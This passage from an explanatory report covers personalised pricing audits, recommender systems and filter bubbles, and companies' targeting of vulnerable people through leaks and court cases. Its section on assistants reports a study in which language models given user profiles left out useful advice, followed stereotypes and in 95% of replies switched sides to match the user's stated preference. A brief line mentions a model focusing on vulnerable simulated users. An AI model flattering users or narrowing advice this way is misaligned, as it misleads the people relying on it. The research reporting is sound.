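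Stock and demand are easier to account for than location, because auditors can have all their shoppers check prices at the same moment, as Karan and colleagues and the Instacart volunteers did. A store that charges more in one district is price discriminating if it does so because customers there have no other shop nearby, but not if it does so because rent or delivery costs more. Keeping every shopper in the same place removes this ambiguity, but it also prevents the audit from detecting prices based on location.

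Discounts can hide a price difference completely. If the pharmacy displayed $36 to everybody and sent Tom a $10 coupon, Mara would pay $36 and Tom $26, but an audit of displayed prices would find nothing. When Karan and colleagues tried their method on the department store Macy's, they found minimal differences, although its site used 50 trackers. They point out that Macy's could send personal coupons to customers who log in, and their automated shoppers never logged in. Consumer Reports investigated personalised coupons at the supermarket chain Kroger in 2025, and Groundwork Collaborative likens them to the targeted offers that Instacart can show on screens attached to shopping carts. Shiller suggested in 2016 that firms present personalised prices as automatically applied coupons to avoid attention.

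An audit that finds no personalised pricing is weak evidence that a seller treats everyone alike. The seller may not have detected the differences between the auditor's invented customers, or may personalise prices only for people with accounts and years of purchases. Shiller (2022) calls one personalised-pricing strategy for online platforms promising "if not already secretly in use".

Regulators can demand documents that auditors never see. FTC staff used that power for their January 2025 study of pricing tools, but the study did not establish how often shops set individual prices. Groundwork Collaborative says the Trump administration then shelved the inquiry. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for information about its use of algorithmic pricing, including its agreements with 14 retailers and brands.

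## Studies of whether recommender systems narrow what people see

Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, popularised the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book, arguing that personalisation narrows what people see, often without their choosing or noticing it. Researchers still disagree about whether he was right. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a paper on recommender design, says his thesis "has held up well empirically". But Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles.

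Part of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. A recommender system might reduce the variety of what it shows someone, reduce the variety of what that person reads, watches or buys, or change their beliefs or tastes. Any of these can happen without the others. A shopper's feed could fill with baby products while she goes on buying crime novels in a bookshop, and someone could read only left-wing news for a year without their views moving left. Whether a feed counts as narrow also depends on the comparison, since it can be less varied than a random sample of a shop's catalogue but more varied than the shop's bestseller list.

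### Counting variety

To measure variety, researchers sort items into categories and work out what share of a person's feed, or of their reading, falls into each. If the shares are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad N = e^{H}$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is zero when everything falls into one category and grows as the shares become more equal. Its exponential, $N$, is the effective number of categories, which is the number of equally large categories that would have the same entropy.

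Studies of shops more often use the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 when every product sells equally well and approaches 1 when one of many products accounts for all the sales.

| How the shares divide | Effective number of categories | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

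The last row shows that the Gini coefficient can mislead if researchers calculate it only over the products a person bought. Someone who buys nothing but coffee then scores 0, the same as someone who divides their purchases evenly among fifty products.

Both measures miss differences within a category. If a researcher classifies all politics podcasts as "news and politics", a listener who replaces a left-wing one with a second right-wing one keeps the same score.

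### Systems that learn from clicks they caused

The feedback loop that could fill Mara's feed with baby products can narrow a feed even for someone who has no preferences at all.

Suppose a video app has three categories, and one user clicks on a tenth of the videos she sees in each. In the first month, the categories happen to make up 50%, 30% and 20% of her feed. Her clicks split the same way, and the app uses these shares as a measure of her tastes. To favour the categories that seem to work best, it then sets each month's feed in proportion to the squares of the previous month's click shares.

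| Month | Category A | Category B | Category C | Effective number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.1 |

If the app had used the shares instead of their squares, her feed would have stayed at about 50, 30 and 20. If it had divided her clicks in each category by the number of videos it showed from that category, the results would have shown that she liked all three equally. How far a real feed narrows therefore depends on design choices that outsiders rarely see.

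Companies seldom let outsiders follow the feedback loop between recommendations and choices for years, so many researchers simulate it. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. It simulates two years of choices with eight recommender systems, each retrained monthly. In each simulated choice, a person follows the system with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and takes one of its top 20 items. Otherwise the person chooses from a list in which 40% of items are popular with everybody, 40% are favourites from that person's past, and 20% are new to them.

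At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had more varied listening, while the difference on Amazon was small. But individual variety fell month by month at every adoption rate, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain from recommendations is illusory.

The simulation does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers included an adoption rate of zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the only cause of the decline. A rule that draws so many of people's own choices from their past favourites could narrow consumption by itself. The researchers also calculated each person's Gini coefficient over only the items that person had consumed, and this figure can rise just because repeat purchases accumulate as the history gets longer.

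The simulation is more informative about customers as a group. On the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for total sales rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption of one system, SpectralCF. Another system, ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to past purchases, sent some of the extra demand to niche products. The simulated people keep buying as often as their real counterparts did even when the recommendations are dull, whereas real people can stop using the app.

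Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a feedback loop on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the company asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random group of users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. In a sample of 200,000 people, 18% of this group and 2% of the control group received a reminder during the week of the campaign.

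The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the company stopped promoting the videos. Luo and colleagues think the system had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The users' reactions to the campaign then revealed this interest, and related videos took up more of their feeds. The researchers inferred this explanation from later recommendations and viewing, and did not directly observe what the system learned.

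The result supports part of Pariser's argument, because a system can stay wrong about people when it never shows them what would correct it. The result also suggests that a small push can end that kind of narrowness, although here the push led people to spend more of the night on the app.

### Shops and streaming services

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a randomised experiment with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products at a large North American online retailer. They compared shoppers who saw recommendations such as "customers who bought this also bought" with shoppers who saw none. Recommendations concentrated total sales on fewer products, and the effect was stronger when the retailer based them on purchases than on page views. However, the variety in an individual shopper's purchases did not always fall, and sometimes it rose.

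Fleder and Hosanagar had shown how this could happen in a theoretical model in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009). Recommendations introduce each person to new products, but they often introduce everyone to the same ones. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues illustrate this with a platform of four users and four items. The table gives their example and then its reverse.

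| | What the four users consume | Effective number for each user | Effective number for the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recommendations | A; B; C; D | 1 | 4 |
| After recommendations that favour A and B | AB; AB; AB; AB | 2 | 2 |
| Before personalisation | AB; AB; AB; AB | 2 | 2 |
| After personalisation | A; B; C; D | 1 | 4 |

Sellers of niche products can also gain sales while losing market share. Lee and Hosanagar found that recommendations raised sales of niche items, but raised those of popular items more. If a hit goes from 1,000 sales to 1,300 and a niche product from 100 to 110, the niche product's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 7.8%.

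The opposite pattern resembles what Holtz and colleagues, several of whom worked at Spotify, found in an experiment there. It ran for two weeks in spring 2019 and covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the app. All of them saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". For some users, a neural network used their music listening and demographic details to choose the ten. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country.

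The personalised shelf raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. It lowered the variety of categories each person streamed by 11.5% but raised variety across all users by 6%. The researchers measured individual variety with entropy, so an 11.5% fall would take a listener with the 50–30–20 split from an effective number of 2.8 categories to about 2.5.

The results of the two experiments may differ partly because they used different baselines. Lee and Hosanagar compared showing recommendations with showing none, while Holtz and colleagues compared personal recommendations with a popularity list, which already pushes people towards the same items. Holtz and colleagues also mention differences in the algorithm, the setting and the measure of variety.

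The Spotify experiment could not produce a feedback loop because the company chose the ten podcasts beforehand, did not update them, and removed the shelf once a user had played or followed any podcast. The effects faded quickly after the two weeks, but personalisation also seemed to influence which podcasts people played from other parts of the app.

An observational study of music listening on Spotify by Anderson and others (2020), summarised by Holtz and colleagues, found that the music people chose for themselves was more varied than the music the algorithm chose. People who came to listen to more varied music over time did so by relying less on the algorithm. This fits the filter-bubble claim, but people who want more variety may stop using recommendations, in which case the algorithm did not cause the difference.

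Anderson and others also found that people with varied tastes were less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to become paying subscribers, which gives the company some reason to avoid narrowing what they hear. Holtz and colleagues say they did not consider whether narrower listening leaves people worse off. Someone who discovers a favourite true-crime podcast and plays nothing else hears less variety but may not lose anything that matters to them.

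### Political feeds

The best evidence on whether recommender systems change beliefs concerns politics, not shopping. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and others replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Nyhan and others reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources.

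Later teams worked without the platforms' cooperation. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues rearranged people's X feeds with a browser extension. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues did the same on X, Facebook and Reddit. Gauthier and colleagues paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed.

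| Experiment | People | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and others, chronological feed | Over 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and others, a third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer or more hostile posts | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party |
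| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | On: 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views. Off: none detected |
| Stray and colleagues, five alternative rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | Gap in warmth between own and other party 1.5 points smaller |

Nyhan's experiment is the most direct test of the idea that one-sided feeds polarise people. Participants saw more from sources on the other side, and their opinions did not measurably change. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), by Naijia Liu and others, reports four experiments that did the opposite, recommending slanted or balanced videos to nearly 9,000 people on a site that looked like YouTube. The effects on policy opinions were limited. Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones.

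Piccardi's team changed how much hostility people saw in their X feeds. Their software moved down posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as opposition to any cooperation with the other party. In a parallel experiment, it added more of these posts. People who saw fewer felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The experiments show that the contents of a feed can change feelings within a week, but they did not test whether a lack of variety does so.

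Gauthier and colleagues included some users who already had the chronological feed, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on. After about seven weeks with it, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect people's party loyalty or their dislike of the other party.

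Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological feeds. For Republicans and independents, the share was 54.2% in algorithmic feeds and 52.4% in chronological ones. The algorithm therefore slanted both groups' feeds towards conservative posts, whereas a filter bubble would have shown Democrats fewer of them.

Other kinds of variety shrank. News outlets supplied 27% of the posts in chronological feeds and 11% in algorithmic ones, while the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. The algorithm also favoured activists from each user's own side.

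Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people who give up the algorithm still follow the accounts it introduced. Some people who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. The same explanation could apply to the Meta experiment, where the chronological feed had no detectable effect and most participants had used the algorithm for years. Continuing to follow these accounts could also limit the value of a legal right to an unprofiled feed. But the 24% of users who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

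Stray's team tested five rankings, which included moving compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and inserting news from 95 outlets with different political leanings. Inserting news was the closest of the five to widening a narrow feed. It reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, but it did not improve participants' knowledge of the news, and they reported a slightly worse experience of the platforms. On average, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. These effects are small partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Many participants also dropped out, and only 3,739 answered the final survey.

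### Assistants that know the user

An AI assistant can narrow someone's options by leaving some out of its advice. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), using 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. They combined 100 requests for advice with 50 user profiles, each listing ten details such as age, finances, health and mood. For each request, they pooled the options that the models offered to any user, about 20 in all, and marked which would be useful to each user. They then measured how many of those useful options a model included in its answers to that user.

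| What the model had about the user | Useful options it offered (average of 13 models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% |
| Past conversations | 55% |
| A profile | 43% |
| Both | 40% |

All 13 models offered fewer useful options when they had a user's profile. What they left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, and Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplifies social stereotypes. Instructing a model to consider first whether it needed the personal details helped only a little. When GPT-5.4-mini had both a profile and past conversations, the instruction raised its score from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% when it had no information about the user.

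The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In a separate analysis of 800 records, the researchers estimated that a profile lowered the share of useful options by about 5.5 percentage points, far less than the gap in the table. A language model judged which options were useful, and human checkers agreed with it 84% of the time. The measure counts every omitted useful option as a loss, although people who ask for advice may prefer a few well-chosen ideas to a long list. The narrowing becomes a problem when users don't know that someone else would have received a longer list.

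The models narrowed the range of viewpoints as well as options. The researchers tested whether the models would stay neutral by reversing the preference stated in a user's profile, and 95% of the replies switched sides to match. A shopper who mentions a favourite brand might therefore hear mostly reasons to buy it, even if no seller has given the assistant a goal.

### Choice or algorithm

A feed can be one-sided because software selects agreeable posts, or because people choose agreeable friends and click on agreeable links. In 2015, Bakshy and others, who worked at Facebook, tried to separate these causes and found that both played a role, with choice playing the larger one. Later researchers have summarised this result differently. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* attributes one-sided feeds to both the algorithm and users' choices, while Holtz and colleagues list the study among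 those that credit choice instead of algorithms.

Ro'ee Levy's 2021 experiment on Facebook suggests that the platform's algorithm still plays a significant role in narrowing what people see. Levy asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side of politics, which made them slightly less polarised. But the algorithm was less likely to show them posts from those outlets than from outlets they agreed with, even when they subscribed to both.

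Giving people more control does not reliably produce variety either. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, compared an ordinary news recommender with a more transparent one that users could adjust. The adjustable version helped people realise that they were in a filter bubble, and most of them ended up with less extreme news, though some made theirs more extreme. Many users moved from the far left or right to the centre and so saw a narrower political range. A more moderate feed can be less varied, since on a left–centre–right scale a feed of only centrist articles has an effective number of 1, while a feed split evenly between left and right has 2.

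Users' choices and the algorithm's recommendations are also hard to separate because each affects the other. The X users in Gauthier's experiment chose to follow conservative activists after the algorithm had shown them those accounts. A researcher who looked only at the list of accounts they followed would attribute the whole list to choice.

### Weeks of evidence and years of use

None of these experiments lasted longer than six months, but many people have used personalised feeds for more than a decade. Stray and colleagues think their six months were enough to capture the lasting effect, because people in the industry report that users adapt to a change in ranking within about three months. That estimate is about how quickly people adapt to a new feed, so it is weaker evidence of whether tastes formed over ten years would have developed differently without personalised feeds.

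The shorter experiments had different results on whether effects last. The effects at Spotify soon faded, while the extra use of the Chinese video app continued for weeks, although both companies had changed what people saw only briefly. This may be because the video app's recommender could learn from how people responded and Spotify's shelf could not. If so, feedback loops matter more than two-week trials suggest. The two services differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm this explanation.

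An experiment on individuals also leaves everyone else's feed unchanged. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, creators would have a reason to make different posts, and people would share different things with their friends. Stray and colleagues expect these responses to strengthen the effect of their rankings. Experiments on individuals could likewise underestimate the harm of a ranking that narrows feeds.

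Companies are better placed than academics to study long-term effects. Spotify keeps a "long-term hold out" group of users out of experiments on the app's home page. Comparing such a group with other users over several years could show whether the effects of small changes in recommendations add up or wear off. Holtz and colleagues excluded the group from their analysis because its members never saw the podcast shelf.

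## Leaked documents, investigations and court cases about vulnerable people

Experiments rarely include vulnerable people, so most evidence about them comes from leaks, sworn testimony, investigations and lawsuits. These records can reveal what a company knew and wanted, which outsiders cannot see by comparing prices or feeds. They often come from people with something at stake, such as a former employee or a claimant seeking damages, so a record's reliability depends partly on who made it and how the company responded.

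### Teenagers' moods at Facebook

On 1 May 2017, the newspaper The Australian reported on a confidential 23-page presentation by Facebook staff in Australia. According to Business Insider, the staff had shared it with one of the country's four largest banks, and it described how Facebook could tell when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". 3B Media News reports that the research covered more than six million young people in Australia and New Zealand and mentioned "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

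Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) called the story misleading. The company said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target ads. It admitted that the research had not followed the company's normal review process.

The published extracts and the denial can both be accurate. Facebook could measure the combined moods of millions of teenagers and tell companies when those moods tend to dip, without letting advertisers target a particular girl when she feels worthless. The presentation included general advice such as "Monday-Thursday is about building confidence; the weekend is for broadcasting achievements." A bank could follow that advice by running its ads on a Monday, which would still use teenagers' insecurity to sell to them but wouldn't require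 a targeting tool.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, who worked there from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017, alleges that it went further. In April 2025 she testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee, in a hearing mostly about Facebook's dealings with China. She said that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or like failures, and shared this with advertisers (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She also said that when a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, the company treated it as a good moment to show her a beauty product.

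Senator Cory Booker later asked how this worked and how common it was. Wynn-Williams (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* that emotional targeting was "widespread" throughout her time at Facebook. As support, she cited 2016 marketing research that advised brands how to "tap into emotions", and a Facebook patent application for inferring traits such as emotional stability from what people post. Neither document shows that an advertiser reached a teenager because of her mood. Companies apply for patents on many things they never build, and advertisers appealed to emotions long before they had logs of people's online activity.

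Her job gave her close contact with the executives, so she is a better witness to their attitudes than to how the ad system worked. She wrote that she could not recall any of them showing concern about exploiting teenagers, though they did worry about the public finding out. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that a document she had given the subcommittee showed the advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. The document would be stronger evidence than the patent, but Blumenthal did not quote from it.

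Meta, Facebook's parent company, described her memoir as a mixture of old claims and "false accusations about our executives". It had also obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped her promoting the book, because she had signed an agreement not to disparage the company. She therefore had something to lose by testifying, and she did so under penalty of perjury, but the selfie example still depends on her word.

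*Facebook still misusing young people's data*, by the campaign group Reset Australia, describes a 2021 test in which Facebook let advertisers target young people interested in gambling, alcohol, smoking or extreme weight loss. Facebook announced that July that it would stop allowing this. The group's later research found that the company was still collecting teenagers' data and using it to show ads. Removing a category from advertisers' targeting options does not stop the platform's own software from learning which teenagers respond to which ads.

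### Lists of people in difficulty

Data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal records, usually give their lists names that show what they are selling. In 2013 staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee reported that brokers sorted people into groups with names such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". The same year, a broker called MEDbase200 advertised lists of rape victims and alcoholics. It removed the list of rape victims after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

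A list like this can also have harmless buyers. In a 2014 study of nine data brokers, the FTC noted that a maker of sugar-free food could use the category "Diabetes Interest" to offer discounts, while an insurer could use it to classify people as higher risk. Proving exploitation therefore requires knowing who bought the list and what they did with it.

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice announced that the marketing company Epsilon would pay $150 million to settle a criminal charge, under an agreement that suspended the prosecution. Some of its employees had sold lists covering more than 30 million people to clients running mail frauds, many of which preyed on older people. This is the clearest case of deliberate targeting described here, because the employees knew what their clients were doing and used Epsilon's data to find the people most likely to respond.

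In 2024 the FTC acted against brokers that sell phone location data, from which buyers can infer illness or distress. Its January order against X-Mode Social and its successor, Outlogic, was the first to ban a broker from selling sensitive location data, such as visits to clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters. The FTC alleged that X-Mode had compiled a group for a medical research company from people who had visited certain specialist doctors around Columbus, Ohio. Its complaint against InMarket listed audiences such as "wealthy and not healthy". Similar orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla followed in December.

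Outlogic replied that the FTC had found no misuse of its data. The dispute ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC alleged that people had not properly agreed to the sales and that the sales exposed them to stigma, stalking and discrimination. It did not need to show that a buyer had exploited anyone. The orders are strong evidence that the harm was possible, and the Epsilon case shows that it was attempted.

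### Scam ads for the people who click on them

In November 2025 Reuters published details from internal Meta documents, in articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024 Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud each day, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

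According to the documents, a person who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more of them, because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. Meta bans an advertiser only if its software is at least 95% certain of fraud. If the software correctly rated 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be frauds, about 90 fraudsters would keep their accounts. Meta charges suspected fraudsters below that threshold more to advertise, which it calls "penalty bids".

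An invented example shows how these two practices could interact. Suppose an auction ranks ads by the advertiser's bid per click multiplied by the chance that the viewer will click. An ordinary shop and a fake investment scheme both bid $1. A typical user has a 1% chance of clicking the shop's ad and a 1.5% chance of clicking the scam. June, a retiree, has clicked on similar scams before, so the system estimates her chance of clicking this one at 3%. As a penalty, Meta counts the suspected scam's bid at half its value. The table gives each ad's score per thousand showings.

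| Viewer | Shop's ad | Scam ad, no penalty | Scam ad, with penalty | Winner with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | $10 | $15 | $7.50 | Shop |
| June | $10 | $30 | $15 | Scam |

The penalty removes the scam from the feeds of people who would probably have ignored it, but June still sees it. Meta shows fewer scam ads overall, as it intended, but the remaining ones go to the people most likely to lose money. The real auction is more complicated, and Reuters does not report whether Meta checked for this effect. If Meta stopped counting clicks on suspect ads as a sign of interest, June's predicted rate would drop back towards 1.5% and the penalty would protect her too.

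Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to supply a better figure. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that, in tests, penalty bids had led to fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The scale of the problem is therefore uncertain, but Meta has not disputed that users who click on scam ads are shown more of them.

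The documents indicate that Meta knew about the problem and limited what it would spend on fixing it, though they contain no sign that staff set out to aim scams at gullible people. In early 2025 managers told the team vetting suspicious advertisers not to take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was not a hard limit. Another document compared expected fines of up to $1 billion with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam ads carrying the greatest legal risk.

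Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers shows that more enforcement could reduce scam advertising. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. The company told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

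### A gambler labelled as a valuable customer

An English lawsuit provides the most detailed record of how a company profiled one vulnerable person. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. He learned what data the company held on him by making a legal request for it. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* reports that the company kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer. Its models predicted, for example, which customers who bet before matches would also bet during them, so that marketers could encourage those customers to do so.

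RTM reportedly lost more than £45,000 over ten years. He claimed that the company sent him an average of two marketing emails a day, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). The Guardian reports, from documents in evidence, that the company labelled him a "high-value" customer and wanted to "win back" his business when he stopped. Its safeguards, meant to end marketing to high-risk customers, did not take effect even though he was spending all his wages. The company thus used the same activity log to predict both his value and his risk, but acted only on the prediction of his value.

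In January 2025 High Court judge Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled that Sky Betting and Gaming had processed a gambler's data unlawfully because he had not properly consented. He had clicked "accept and close" on the cookie notice and ticked boxes without reading the terms. She found that his gambling had impaired his ability to choose freely, so his clicks were not valid consent. She limited the ruling to his case and to that period, since betting companies had changed their practices. The company said that it "fundamentally" disagreed and had made significant changes over the previous six years.

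In the passage that Decision Marketing quotes, the judge said that the company's profiling was "parasitic on the obtaining of the data" and the delivery of the marketing, meaning that it had no separate purpose and so no legal basis of its own. This was a technical point, though the word "parasitic" in headlines sounds like a judgment on character.

The Court of Appeal overturned her ruling on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby (2026), in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer signified agreement by a clear action, such as ticking a box. It must also show that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, judged by what passed between the two sides and the structure of their relationship. The customer's state of mind, including any addiction, is irrelevant.

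The argument for this test is that a company with many customers can design a clear form but can't examine each person's state of mind, so under Collins Rice's approach it could never be sure that a tick was valid. The drawback is that a tick from someone acting under a compulsion counts as much as anyone else's. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator, supported an objective test but proposed an exception for cases where the company knew or should have known about the addiction. The betting company accepted that exception, but Warby rejected it, partly because a court would then have to investigate two states of mind instead of one.

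RTM may still win on other grounds. Data-protection law requires companies to use data fairly, and Warby suggested that processing might be unfair if the company knew or should have known that something had compromised a person's ability to choose. The trial judge had made no finding that the company had reason to know RTM was a problem gambler. The court sent the case back to the High Court, where RTM's fairness claims remain undecided.

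Warby also noted that the company built its customer profiles mainly from customers' transactions and used cookies for ads on other websites, which were not part of RTM's complaint. Blocking cookies would therefore have done little for RTM, since a betting site must record every bet to pay its customers. In September 2024 the Commissioner separately reprimanded the company's parent because a pixel on the Sky Bet site had helped set about 40 third-party marketing cookies without users' valid consent.

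### What the company knew

Other gambling cases have depended on whether the company knew about the addiction. In a case brought by a gambler's business associate, a London judge found that Paddy Power did know. According to the Business Post's *Judge censures Paddy Power for encouraging punter with 'unsustainable' gambling habit*, the company gave the gambler VIP treatment, bonuses and lavish hospitality despite knowing that his gambling was out of control.

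Birches Health's *Betting company ordered to repay losses of user with gambling addiction* reports a similar case in Sweden, where the Supreme Court in July 2025 upheld an order for a Betsson subsidiary to repay a customer €527,395. Birches Health sells treatment for gambling addiction, so it is not a neutral source. It reports that the company had made the customer a VIP in 2012, increased its personalised promotions, given him dedicated staff and used behavioural analytics to target him, although he had a documented gambling disorder.

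Lee Gibson lost £1,480,728.84 over ten years on Betfair's betting exchange and sued for much of it but recovered nothing, according to *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair*, by the law firm CMS. The High Court held that gambling companies owe customers no general duty of care. His appeal failed, CMS explains, because Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. His losses were more than 30 times the sum reported for RTM, so large losses alone did not prove that the company should have noticed.

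If liability depends on actual knowledge, a company that analyses its customers' spending has a reason not to look for signs of distress. The words "ought to have known" are meant to remove that reason, but they work only if courts ask what a company with 500 data points on a customer could have worked out, not just what its staff noticed.

### Deliberate and unintended targeting

Targeting is deliberate when someone chooses people because of a weakness, as Epsilon's staff did when they sold fraudsters lists of likely victims. It is unintended when software designed to increase clicks or sales ends up focusing on vulnerable people because they respond more, as a language model did with simulated users in a study by Williams and colleagues.

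The betting site from the earlier example shows that a company can target vulnerable people without knowing who they are. The site has 10,000 users, 200 of whom have a gambling problem. Suppose 40% of problem gamblers click on any email offer, compared with 4% of other users. The site doesn't know who has a problem, and sends each new offer to the people who clicked on the previous one.

| Offer | Sent to | Problem gamblers among them | Share |
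|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 10,000 users | 200 | 2% |
| Second | 472 who clicked the first | 80 | 17% |
| Third | 48 who clicked both | 32 | 67% |

By the third offer, two-thirds of the recipients are problem gamblers, though no one at the site has mentioned addiction or looked at a medical record. The share would be lower on a real site, because some people who bet often without a gambling problem would also click every time.

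The two kinds of targeting need different remedies. A ban on choosing customers by addiction or debt would stop a broker from selling Epsilon's lists, and investigators could enforce it by looking for list names or incriminating emails. The ban would not affect the targeting in the table, which involves no such list or email. A regulator would instead have to check who receives the offers and require the site to change its rule, for example by limiting how many offers anyone gets, stopping marketing to people whose spending rises sharply, or training its software on something other than clicks.

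Fining the site for its intentions would also be the wrong response in the second case, because the marketers may sincerely believe they are sending offers to people who like them. Adjusting the software would be too mild a response to a company like Paddy Power, whose staff knew the customer was addicted and arranged hospitality for him in person.

In many cases the harm is unintended at first, but leaving the system unchanged becomes a decision once the company finds out. Meta made that decision after its staff documented that scams were reaching people like June, even if it never wanted them to. RTM's case may depend on the same point, if the High Court considers whether Sky Betting and Gaming should have recognised a gambling problem in the records it was using to sell to him. The Facebook Australia presentation is harder to classify because the published extracts show that staff were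 selling insights about teenagers' insecurity, but not that anyone targeted a teenager because of it.

### How common it is and how much harm it adds

We can't tell from these records how common such targeting is, because a case becomes public only if somebody leaks documents, investigates or sues. RTM had to overcome his addiction, request his data from several companies and find lawyers. Most gamblers in his position will never do this, so lawsuits miss many cases. The cases that do reach court also tend to be the most extreme, so they are a poor guide to how companies treat a typical customer. AWO, the law firm that represented RTM, suggested that gambling companies might have illegally profiled thousands or tens of thousands of vulnerable customers. But AWO extrapolated from one client and relied on a ruling that no longer stands.

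Some of the records include large counts, but these don't measure how many people were harmed. Sky Betting and Gaming held hundreds of data points on each customer, which shows that profiling was routine but not how many problem gamblers it reached. Epsilon's 30 million names include everyone on the lists, whether or not they lost money.

The harm that targeting adds is even harder to establish. RTM claimed that the marketing made him gamble more, but the trial dealt only with whether the company had broken the law, leaving compensation for later. He activated his account in April 2017 and the direct marketing began on 28 July. Comparing his betting before and after that date might not show the marketing's effect, because the appeal court concluded that he had most likely opted in himself two days earlier. If he did so because he was already gambling more, his losses would have risen even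 if the emails had no effect.

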